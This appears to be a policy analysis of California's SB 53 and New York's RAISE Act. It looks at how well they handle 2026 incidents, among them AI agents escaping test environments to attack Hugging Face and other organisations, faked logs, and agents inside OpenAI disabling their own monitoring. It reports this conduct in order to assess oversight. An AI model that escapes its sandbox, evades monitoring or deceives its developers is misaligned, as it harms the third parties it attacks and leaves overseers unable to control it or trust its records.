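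Other officials had to ask for information that no law had given them. On August 4, a group of state attorneys general complained in a letter to OpenAI that it had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated. The letter, sent by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), cites news reports, including one from Reuters that OpenAI had taken a week to notice the attack. Members of Congress also demanded records, with little success.

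OpenAI let outside investigators in but limited their work to 18 days of activity, and the investigators agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. An incident report to the state might not have covered the response either, since the required contents are brief.

Wiener believes that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. He wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, so he has a stake in the comparison. He told KQED in July that he still thought SB 53 was strong, but by September he was saying publicly that dropping the earlier bill had been a mistake.

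### Breaches that took longer to surface

Hugging Face noticed its intruders within days, but other incidents took months to become public. The table shows the closest match in SB 53's definition for each incident.

| Incident | When it happened | How it came out | Does it meet the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July | The victim announced it, then OpenAI took responsibility | Officials say no, but the deception category is arguable |
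| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | From April | Anthropic disclosed it in late July | Probably not |
| OpenAI models obtain non-public data from Australian government websites | June | The state's November lawsuit describes it | Probably not |
| Agents linked to OpenAI hijack a German website | May | A press report in September | Probably not |
| OpenAI agents used inside the company prove able to disable monitoring | Date not public | OpenAI reported it in October | Possibly, as deception |

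Anthropic's case is the clearest of these. In July, it announced that its Claude models had got out of their test environments and entered three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Anadolu Agency reported that month that the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April, so some of the victims' customers may have gone three months without knowing. A model that attacks a real company during a hacking exercise has not necessarily deceived its developer, and, unlike at OpenAI, there are no reports of faked logs. Without deception, injury or enormous damage, Anthropic probably had nothing to report under SB 53.

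The Australian incident shows a different gap. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. The state also refers to attacks on foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information, which may be the same case, and says that OpenAI and others identified those attacks only after the one on Hugging Face. SB 53 counts deaths, injuries and property damage. Leaked medical records harm patients but probably fall outside these categories, so an agent could copy a whole country's health records without creating a duty to report.

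The German case became public only because Reuters linked OpenAI to it, nearly four months after agents hijacked the site. Mission Local includes the German, Anthropic and Meta incidents among those SB 53 did not cover.

The monitoring failure fits the law best. According to the state's lawsuit, as reported by the Associated Press, OpenAI found that AI agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. If agents did this to avoid scrutiny while doing ordinary work, the exclusion for tests would not apply. The state would still have to show a materially greater catastrophic risk, but a model that can turn off its own supervision presumably poses the kind of risk legislators had in mind. OpenAI may have reported this to the Office of Emergency Services, but outsiders have no way of knowing.

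Most of these incidents would probably have fallen outside New York's nearly identical definition too, though the state's new office may be able to require more reports.

### Has California sought a penalty?

Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack by early September, and he served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month. In *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), his office described the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry and said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California's laws. The announcement mentioned two new laws on chatbots and toys that the office was ready to enforce, but not SB 53. Cheng (2026) reports in *Rob Bonta* that he also said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

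On November 16, the California Attorney General sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The first page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two legal grounds, the state's unfair competition law and its law on public nuisances, meaning activities that endanger or obstruct a community. SB 53 is not listed, but the unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices, so the state could perhaps use it to bring in a breach of SB 53.

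Bonta has therefore sought penalties from a frontier developer, OpenAI, but under laws older than SB 53. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million. It also wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

SB 53 may still have indirectly influenced the state's accusations against OpenAI. The state accuses the company of ignoring its internal policies and misleading the public about its safeguards, and SB 53 also prohibits breaking a published framework and making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the state also cites assurances that OpenAI gave for years before the law existed, so it could probably have made much the same accusation without SB 53.

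The lawsuit has already revealed more than the incident-reporting rules have. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to Bonta's staff that its agents escaped its control over 80 times in tests. IBTimes UK notes that these are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor. The state says OpenAI has refused to provide details of every escape and has answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages, so nobody outside the company can judge how serious the escapes were.

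OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the state had singled the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and shared information with Bonta's office. Much of what the public knows about the July attack does come from OpenAI. Other developers may have had as many incidents, published nothing and attracted less attention. No court has ruled on the allegations.

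### What the state will publish, and when

The Office of Emergency Services' first anonymised summary of critical safety incidents is due from January 1, 2027. Until then, the public cannot find out how many incident reports developers have filed, if any, or which companies filed them. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, and so are employees' reports, according to the text of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack. Legislators can receive incident reports, but their copies may have gaps where companies claim trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025).

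The summaries of risks from internal use may be the greater loss. Developers submit them in confidence through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. A large developer on the standard three-month schedule would have sent about three by the end of September. If OpenAI followed that schedule, one summary would have been due around the end of June, after it had detected irregular activity and before the attack on Hugging Face. It would be useful to know whether that summary mentioned the problem. If it did, the state had a warning and did not prevent the attack. If it didn't, either OpenAI had not understood the activity or the summary left out something important. The yearly report covers critical safety incidents, so it need not include this information.

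The first report could also be accurate but misleading. Under the interpretation Snow gave legislators, the Hugging Face attack was not a critical safety incident, and most of the 80 losses of control probably weren't either. The office could therefore report no critical safety incidents for 2026, even though one company lost control of its agents dozens of times that year.

In August, OpenAI called on California to strengthen its law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose that company's confidential information, Engadget reports. This requirement would cover what happened at Hugging Face. In the passages Engadget quotes, OpenAI also asked for better security, but not for a duty to tell the state or the victims what the monitoring finds. A company could therefore comply with such a rule without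 disclosing the escapes it detected.

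## Can regulators, auditors and researchers act on what is disclosed?

A safety document that no customer reads can still reduce a risk if an official, an auditor or a journalist reads it and gets the developer to act. For this to work, the developer must publish or file something true, a competent person must read it, that reader must have some way to put pressure on the developer, and the developer must respond by changing what it does. If each of these four steps worked 70% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence would work about 24% of the time.

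### Where the channel can break

A developer's disclosures can be true but omit most of what matters. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of agents in testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. If the state is right, someone relying on OpenAI's publications would have known about roughly a third of these incidents.

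Readers also need the expertise to interpret what is disclosed. Suppose a transparency report lists a model's score of 60 percent on a test of knowledge about handling viruses. The score means little to someone who doesn't know how a trained virologist would do or whether the test covers the hard part of making a weapon. Many of the people who know these things work for the developers.

Someone who recognizes a danger from a disclosure may be unable to make the developer act on it. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets officials block a release, and outside researchers can only complain. A developer under pressure may also change the document rather than its conduct, since both laws let it lower its own published standards if it explains why.

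### Two positions in Sacramento

California's Office of Emergency Services mostly deals with fires, floods, earthquakes and the 911 system. The governor's 2026–27 budget proposed 1,914 positions for the office, including two for SB 53 at $618,000 a year, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). It also proposed three positions and $668,000 to help cities and counties plan for pets in evacuations.

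The two SB 53 positions were for setting up the systems through which developers and the public report incidents and large developers submit their summaries of internal risks. This work mainly involves receiving documents. The money was for a fiscal year that began in July 2026, six months after the law took effect. Because of late amendments, the estimates legislators saw before passing the bill left out the office's costs. In March, committee staff recommended leaving the funding decision open, so the final figures may differ.

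Two people could probably read everything the office receives. If eight large developers each filed four summaries a year, that would be 32 documents. Checking the summaries is much harder. If a developer reports that an internal model showed no sign of evading oversight, an official would need the test results, and perhaps the model itself, to know whether the developer had tested for this properly. SB 53 does not appear to give the office a right to demand either.

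The office does have some relevant expertise. One contributor to the Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues now works there, and the California Cybersecurity Integration Center runs the reporting portal. Escalon Times' *AI cyber defense program now under consideration* describes the center as the state's hub for cyber threat intelligence and for helping critical infrastructure operators. If a developer reported that its model had found a way into power companies' control systems, the center's staff would know whom to call. Their experience with biological weapons or with models that deceive their developers is less obvious.

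The state's Department of Justice, which enforces SB 53, was to get eight positions and $2.2 million in the first year, more than three times the emergency office's share.

### New York's bank supervisor

New York's DIGIT office has no record to judge yet because the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Its funding looks more secure than California's because large developers must pay its running costs, while California's money comes from the state's general fund, where it competes with schools and hospitals. New York sets the charge, so a developer can't reward a friendly regulator with more work, as a client might reward a friendly auditor.

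DIGIT's parent, the Department of Financial Services, mainly supervises banks and insurers. The law firm Alston & Bird points out that the RAISE Act extends the department's authority to large AI developers outside finance. The department has experience running a reporting system, because its 2017 cybersecurity rule requires financial firms to report serious incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline the act sets for AI developers. But its examiners know far more about banks than about AI models, and the new office will probably have to compete with the developers for a small pool of specialists.

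The table compares what the two offices can do once a report arrives.

| Task | California's Office of Emergency Services | New York's DIGIT office |
|---|---|---|
| Sort reports by urgency | Must review developers' incident reports | Same |
| Warn or refer | Can send reports to legislators, the governor, and state and federal agencies | Can send reports to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general |
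| Require new kinds of report | No | Yes, by regulation |
| Impose penalties | No, the attorney general must sue | Only over ownership statements and unpaid fees |
| Advise legislators | Yearly anonymised summary of incidents | Yearly summary, which can recommend changes to the act |
| Stop a release | No | No |

Suppose a developer reports that a model hid its behaviour from the company's monitoring during ordinary work. Either office could treat the report as urgent, question the developer, and alert federal officials and the attorney general. The developer could decline to answer and release the model the same week. The attorney general could sue if the release broke the developer's framework. Otherwise, officials could do little under these laws beyond telling legislators.

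New York could also write a rule requiring developers to publish an account of such events once the danger has passed. Davis Polk, another law firm, notes that the department must first give notice and take public comments, so a rule would come too late for the incident that prompted it. The office probably could not use this power to set safety standards. State Senator Gounardes's bill directing the office to set them would hardly be necessary if it already had to.

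### Is evidence for later laws the main benefit?

Since neither office can do much to a developer directly, the best argument for these laws may be that they help legislators write better ones. Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes so quickly that legislators who act early may commit to rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Disclosure offers a way out, because developers start providing evidence now and legislators can decide on stricter rules when they know more. California's legislators made a similar point in SB 53's findings, which refer to building a "robust and transparent evidence environment" (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

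This argument holds only if the evidence reaches legislators before they decide and changes what they write.

New York's legislators copied much of California's SB 53 and finished amending the RAISE Act in March 2026, when SB 53 had been in force for less than three months.

On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate AI auditors. On September 18, he signed Executive Order N-9-26, which moved up some of those laws' deadlines by about a year and asked state agencies to recommend further changes by November 16. The Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with four outside experts, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor who studies how law can govern AI.

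Besides the state standards, outside testing and shutdown power that Newsom announced, the group proposed cutting the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 48 hours. It also wanted developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The state could cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors, a proposal that the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents as a way to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

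Developers' SB 53 filings played little visible part in any of this. SB 813 and AB 1405 both date from early 2025, before SB 53 passed. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes the order to public alarm after AI agents attacked other companies, and mentions a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic with a warning that the technology could "kill all humans". Neither the attacks nor the researcher's fears became public through SB 53.

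Some of the main proposals were older still. Outside auditors and a "kill switch" were both in the vetoed SB 1047. Wiener said he was glad to see that framework "still being used to guide policy in 2026". The attacks seem to have given Newsom a reason to accept ideas he had already seen.

The timetable also worked against SB 53. The experts finished in mid-November 2026 and legislators can propose bills from December 7, but the emergency office's first summary of incidents isn't due until January. Even then, the office must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. The Government Operations Agency consulted the emergency office, so officials who had read the confidential filings may have influenced the recommendations, but outsiders can't tell whether they did.

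SB 53 still deserves some credit. State officials identified a specific gap when they told legislators that the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold, and the wider reporting that experts called for would close it. Newsom's order also asked how independent organizations could verify the frameworks and risk assessments that SB 53 requires. An audit is easier to order when every large developer already has to write the document being audited. But legislators learned these things from the text of the law and a public hearing, and the confidential reports may have added nothing.

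Ziosi and colleagues expect California to need more than SB 53, including better evaluation of models and fuller information about serious incidents. One year is also a short time to test the law. The recommendations have no legal force unless legislators act. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with legislators to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law".

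### Why an unchecked claim is weak evidence

Stricter reporting rules would be of limited use if nobody could check the reports. A developer's report that its tests found no dangerous capability is weaker evidence of safety the more often developers of dangerous models would report the same thing.

Suppose 20 of 100 new models are dangerous. All 80 safe models get a clean report. So do 14 of the dangerous ones, because the tests were weak, the developer read the results generously or it chose its words carefully. Of the 94 models with clean reports, 14 are dangerous. A clean report therefore lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 20 percent to about 15 percent, which is hardly enough to justify changing a decision.

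Suppose instead that an auditor repeats the tests and catches all but two of the dangerous models. Only 82 models then get a clean report, and about 2.4 percent of them are dangerous. The published statement could be identical in both cases. These figures are invented, but a state that relies on developers' own reports is in the first position, and a fine for false statements has little effect if nobody would detect them.

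Earlier drafts of both laws included more checks. When Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act, his memo said that AI developers should have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the final act keeps the plan and the incident reports. It drops the third-party review and the employee protection, which would have helped others find out whether the plan was working. Bores's office thought existing labour law already covered most of the employee protection.

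### Who will check the developers?

Illinois went further than California and New York with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Most large frontier developers do business across the country, so an Illinois audit could uncover problems that also matter in the other two states. The audits' usefulness will depend on what the auditors can see, who reads their findings, and what standard they audit against. An auditor who compares a developer's conduct with the developer's own framework can discover a skipped test, but not that the framework required too little.

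California has begun at the other end, by deciding who may call themselves an auditor. "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework," Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told CBS News. Under her law, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of an AI system's compliance with state law from January 2029 without registering with the state. A law-firm summary on Mondaq sets out the main rules for independence:

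- an auditor can't take a job if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity;
- it can't evaluate its own earlier work;
- it can't assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client within the past 12 months.

An audit report must describe the work's limitations and whether the client followed its internal safety standards. The registry should open in 2027, though the Mondaq article gives both May 1 and December 1 as the deadline.

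SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of auditor, the independent verification organization, which must show the state that it has expertise in assessing AI risks. These organizations will report every year on their methods, their governance and any funding that bears on their independence. Neither law requires developers to hire either kind of auditor, but SB 813 gives them some reason to, because it makes an audit relevant evidence if someone sues them over harm.

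A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can also replace it. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies so that they will be invited back. Newsom's experts suggested that state officials consider assigning auditors to developers. They also want the state to license the verification organizations and revoke the licenses of those that lose their independence or competence.

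UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that, under the same proposals, verification organizations would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess developers continually, and give regulators their findings without redactions. This would fix several weak points in the indirect channel. Officials would get checked claims in a form they could understand, and the shutdown power would let them act on those claims. But the emergency office would have to investigate after every shutdown, and it could hardly do that with two people.

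In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to letting them in. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. These evaluators could see a model during training and internal use, months before a transparency report is due. An evaluator with access to OpenAI's logs might have asked about the irregular activity in May, before the agents attacked Hugging Face.

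An evaluator might also have missed it, or noticed it but been unable to tell anyone. The companies' offers are voluntary, so each company can decide what its evaluators see and when they leave, much as OpenAI limited what the Hugging Face investigators could examine. An embedded evaluator would be much more useful with a legal right to report a danger to the state without the company's permission. Newsom's order asked his experts whether to place state-approved verification organizations inside frontier developers, which could provide that right.

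### Researchers, journalists and insiders

Researchers and journalists have no access to the confidential reports and no formal powers over developers, so they depend most on what developers publish. There appears to be no documented case yet of a developer changing its conduct after an outsider found an error in a document that SB 53 required. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex came closest, but there is no sign that OpenAI added the safeguards the group said were missing.

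In some older cases, the developer fixed the problem. In March 2025, Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without the usual model card. Journalists and researchers complained, and Google published a short card about three weeks later. It had called the release experimental and said that documentation would follow, so the complaints may only have sped up publication. A missing document is also easier to notice than any other kind of disclosure error. SB 53 now makes such an omission unlawful.

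Outsiders changed more substantial work at OpenAI in the summer of 2025, before it released gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI had deliberately trained more dangerous versions of the models to estimate what a malicious user might be able to do with them, and it asked METR and other outside reviewers to criticise the method. The model card lists which of their recommendations OpenAI adopted and which it did not. This is good evidence that competent readers can improve a developer's tests, but OpenAI had invited these readers and given them details before the release. People who first see a transparency report on release day are in a much weaker position to do this.

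Journalists had their clearest success with documents that OpenAI had never meant to publish. In May 2024, Vox reported on leaked exit papers under which former employees could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Within days, OpenAI said it would not enforce those terms. No published framework would have contained them, and SB 53's protection for employees does not cover someone who goes to a journalist. Newsom's experts recommended extending the protection to contractors and former employees.

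The Hugging Face attack also led OpenAI to promise tighter controls on its agents, more isolated places to test them, and more spending on catching misconduct early, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The pressure came from a break-in that the victim announced, and it would probably have come without any disclosure law. OpenAI's later publications did give the state material for its lawsuit, which cites the company's own October report on the monitoring failure, according to the Associated Press.

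Legislators hoped that outsiders would do more than this with the published documents. An independent researcher could, for example, repeat a developer's tests and show that they understate what a model can do. But she can test only the public version, with its safeguards on, while the Hugging Face attack involved experimental models with their cyber safeguards off. She would also need a lot of computing power. SB 53 provides for CalCompute, a public computing cloud that would give researchers cheaper access, but it still needs money. The experts suggested funding it with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay their auditors.

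## Does disclosure make developers answerable in court?

Officials and researchers can do little to make a developer act on what it discloses, but a court can order it to pay damages or change its practices. A published safety document can be used in court in four ways. The state can seek a penalty if the document is false or the developer breaks the promises in it. Customers or investors can claim that the document misled them. Someone injured by a model can use it to show which precautions the developer itself thought reasonable. It can also help prove that the developer knew about a danger before anyone was hurt.

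Only the attorneys general can seek penalties under SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Neither law gives injured people a right to sue, but older kinds of claim remain available. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces a clause stating that the act's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". New York's penalty provision, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, has no such clause, but it preserves a developer's right to argue that another person or factor caused the harm, which suggests legislators expected injured people to sue developers under other laws.

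### Penalties for false statements and broken promises

An attorney general who sues under either act doesn't have to show that anyone was hurt. If a large developer promises in its framework to run a certain test before every release, the attorney general needs to show only that the promise applied and that the developer skipped the test. A case about a false statement is harder, because the developer can argue that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists this good-faith exception among the amendments to SB 53, along with one that lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million.

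The hypothetical safeguard from the discussion of customers costs $40 million a year, while the final maximum fine is $1 million. A developer that promised the safeguard and left it out would save far more than the fine, unless a court counted each model or each day as a separate violation, and SB 53 has no rule for counting them. Losing the case could still cost the developer more than the fine, since injured people could cite the result in their own suits.

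### Claims that a developer misled customers or investors

Under California's unfair competition law, the attorney general can sue over a business practice that is unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public. A private customer can also sue, but only if the practice cost her money or property. Most potential victims of an AI catastrophe have never bought anything from the developer or read its statements, so they would struggle to show that those statements caused their losses.

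New York has a similar split. JD Supra's *Governor Hochul Signs New York FAIR Business Practices Act* describes an agreement under which private people may sue only over deceptive acts, and only the attorney general may challenge unfair or abusive ones. An act is now unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that is not reasonably avoidable and that the benefits do not outweigh. This definition fits harm to outsiders rather well, but according to Hinshaw's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment*, legislators kept an existing rule that limits the law to conduct directed at consumers.

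California's November 2026 lawsuit is the clearest case so far of a state using an AI developer's public safety statements against it. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls it the first state suit over the cyberattacks. The California Attorney General's Office points to OpenAI's assurances that its experiments were under strict control and constant oversight, and alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. The office's announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), objects that the public "should not be forced to bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments. That is almost exactly what Circular A-4 means by an externality, although the state is suing partly under a law about deceiving consumers.

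It gets around the mismatch with its second claim, public nuisance, which doesn't depend on anyone having relied on OpenAI's statements.

Other states have sued OpenAI over what it told its users. Florida filed a ten-count suit on June 1, 2026, with claims including deceptive practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation. It seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office accuses the company of "falsely assuring users it was safe". Texas alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable without adequate guardrails, FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* reports. OpenAI replied that it works with experts to reduce risks and that any standards should cover the whole industry. Both suits mainly concern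 dangers to people who use the chatbot, which better-informed customers could partly avoid.

At least one private plaintiff has relied directly on a developer's safety commitments. In *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, an essay republished by Today Headline, a Hawaii resident describes his 2025 federal suit to keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI could demonstrate the safety measures it had called for. He says OpenAI abandoned its promise to devote 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that AI regulation is a political question. Standing was another obstacle, because federal courts generally hear only people who have suffered, or are about to suffer, an injury of their own.

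A state can avoid these difficulties by obtaining a promise directly. When Attorney General Rob Bonta cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. If OpenAI broke such an agreement, the state could rely on it without having to prove that the public had been misled.

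Investors can sue separately under federal securities law. An investor who bought shares must generally show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a materially false statement, that she relied on it, and that she lost money when the truth came out. A framework that describes tests nobody ran could support such a claim. The suit compensates only for losses in share value, which SB 53 does not count when it defines a catastrophe, and people injured by the model receive nothing from it. Still, the prospect of paying shareholders gives managers a reason to keep their safety documents accurate.

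### A framework as evidence of reasonable care

Negligence is the claim best suited to an injured person who was not the developer's customer. California's general rule makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). The injured person has to show that the developer owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and caused her injury as a result. In 2025, the estate of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had fed the delusions of her son, who killed her and then himself, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*.

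Published frameworks could make it much easier to show what a reasonable developer would have done. A plaintiff can use them to show that the developer had itself described a precaution, or that four of its rivals were already using it. Otherwise, she has to persuade a jury through expert witnesses that the precaution was practical and worth its cost.

A developer that breaks a promise isn't necessarily negligent, because it may have promised more than reasonable care requires. But SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so a lawyer might argue that breaking one violates a safety statute. California courts can presume negligence from such a violation if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of injury to that kind of person. The argument seems plausible in California, where the act preserves existing remedies, but New York courts might reject it as an indirect way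 of bringing a private suit.

Causation would often be the hardest part to prove. Suppose a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, and the developer had skipped a promised test of the model's hacking ability. The hospital must still show, with little help from the developer's framework, that the test would have revealed the problem, that the developer would then have fixed it, and that the criminal would not have succeeded with another model.

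### Proof of what the developer knew

A developer has a good defence to many claims if it could not have foreseen the danger, but its own safety documents can take that defence away. Both state laws define a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk", so a developer that publishes an assessment of one will find it hard to call the same kind of accident unforeseeable. Knowing about the danger can also increase the damages, because California juries can award punitive damages, on top of compensation, against a defendant that consciously disregarded other people's safety.

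Bonta is using OpenAI's publications in this way. He points out that the company warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The Associated Press reports that he also cites an OpenAI research report, published this November, which found that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. This gives developers an incentive not to study such problems, since their research gives the state more to quote.

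The most damaging evidence against a developer may come from inside the company. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI over a former boyfriend who had stalked her and, she claims, used ChatGPT to do it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) reproduces parts of her complaint. She alleges that OpenAI's automated safety system flagged the man for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and closed his account, and that an employee reopened it the next day. She warned the company in November 2025 and says it promised to act but did nothing. Reuters reports that OpenAI also faces more than 30 suits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The province has sued too, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered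 the public* (2026).

These plaintiffs could argue that OpenAI knew without relying on a disclosure law. But SB 53 may create more records of this kind, because large developers send the state confidential summaries of internal risks. The act does not bar a court from ordering a developer to produce its own copies, or the full text of documents it published with redactions. The duty to write an assessment could therefore matter more in court than the duty to publish one.

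### When the same documents protect the developer

A developer can also use its documents as a defence in court. If it followed its framework, it can tell the jury that it identified the danger, published its plan, reported to the state and did everything it said it would. A modest framework works nearly as well as a demanding one, because jurors may not know what has been left out. If every developer publishes similar modest promises, each can also claim to have met the industry's standard. A plain warning about a model's risks makes it harder for a customer to claim she was deceived, but it is no defence to a stranger's negligence claim.

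An early version of California's SB 813, the law that now sets up the voluntary tier of AI auditors, would have given developers much stronger legal protection. Private organisations would have certified AI models, and certification would have been a complete defence to claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifying organisations. The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned in its analysis that immunity relieves people of the responsibility to take care and leaves victims to bear their own losses.

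Legislators weakened the defence in stages (see the bill versions in CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). They replaced the complete defence with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a plaintiff could rebut. Under the final law, the fact that an audit met a recognised standard is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a suit over harm. A law firm writing on Mondaq says the exact meaning is unclear, but thinks courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

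Audits also carry some legal risk for the developer. Under AB 1405, the companion law on auditors, a report must list remedies for any deficiencies it finds, and the auditor must keep its records for at least ten years. If a developer ignored the list, a future plaintiff would have a dated record of what the developer should have fixed. An audit protects a developer most when the auditor asks easy questions, which gives developers another reason to pick a lenient auditor.

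### The limit set by what courts can collect

Even if disclosure, on balance, helps injured people win in court, it will do little to prevent an accident so large that the developer could never pay the damages.

The hypothetical safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident by 0.1 percentage points. If a court were certain to make the developer pay for all the harm, the safeguard would be worth $100 million a year to the developer, which would be willing to spend the $40 million. But if the developer's assets and insurance total $20 billion, it can't lose more than that in court, so even with certain liability the safeguard would be worth only 0.1 percent of $20 billion to it, or $20 million a year.

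Suppose a developer would owe $20 million if victims won in court. If victims have a 20 percent chance of winning, the developer's expected liability is $4 million, so its incentive to add a safeguard is also $4 million. If disclosure gives victims better evidence and raises their chance to 60 percent, the incentive grows to $12 million. A developer weighing only this liability would still leave out a safeguard that costs more than $12 million.

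Suppose a smaller accident would cost $2 billion, and a safeguard, also costing $40 million a year, would cut its yearly chance from 10 percent to 5 percent. The benefit to society is again $100 million a year, but this time the developer could pay for all the damage.

| Chance that victims win | Incentive to prevent the $2 billion accident | Incentive to prevent the $100 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
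| 20 percent | $20 million | $4 million |
| 60 percent | $60 million | $12 million |
| Certain | $100 million | $20 million |

For the $2 billion accident, better evidence leads the developer to install the safeguard by raising victims' chance of winning in court from 20 percent to 60 percent. The developer installs it only when that chance exceeds 40 percent, which is the safeguard's cost divided by its benefit.

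If victims win with probability *q*, the safeguard lowers the yearly chance of an accident by *d*, the harm is *L* and the courts can collect at most *A*, then the developer's incentive is *q* × *d* times the smaller of *L* and *A*. Disclosure can raise *q* but not *A*. For a developer with $20 billion of assets facing the $100 billion accident, the safeguard would not pay for itself even if victims were certain to win, because the break-even chance is 200 percent. A developer that could pay $67 billion would install it at a 60 percent chance, so liability works better against the richest companies, as long as they can still pay after the accident. Lawsuits are also one reason a company's value would fall after a disaster, so this incentive overlaps with the one shareholders already have.

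Both accidents exceed the $1 billion threshold in the state laws, so developers' assessments should cover both. Disclosure therefore helps victims in court most when an accident causes more than $1 billion in damage but no more than the developer can pay. This range probably includes many serious cyberattacks but not a pandemic.

The limit applies to damages, though, not to court orders. Reuters reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI test and develop its models safely, after an attack that killed nobody. An order to install the $40 million safeguard would bind a developer with $5 billion as firmly as one with $500 billion. The judge would have to decide what safe testing involves, and a published framework could help again. Judges may be reluctant to invent safety standards for AI laboratories, but they could order a developer to keep the promises in its framework and not to weaken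 them without the court's permission.

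## What does mandated disclosure cost, and when can it do harm?

SB 53 should cost California about $2.7 million a year to run after the first year, according to budget figures that the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee considered in March 2026. The Department of Justice would get $2.1 million of that, and the Office of Emergency Services the rest. The total is small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars or more that developers spend on training a single frontier model. The more serious costs would come from how developers, attackers and legislators respond to disclosure.

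### What states and developers pay

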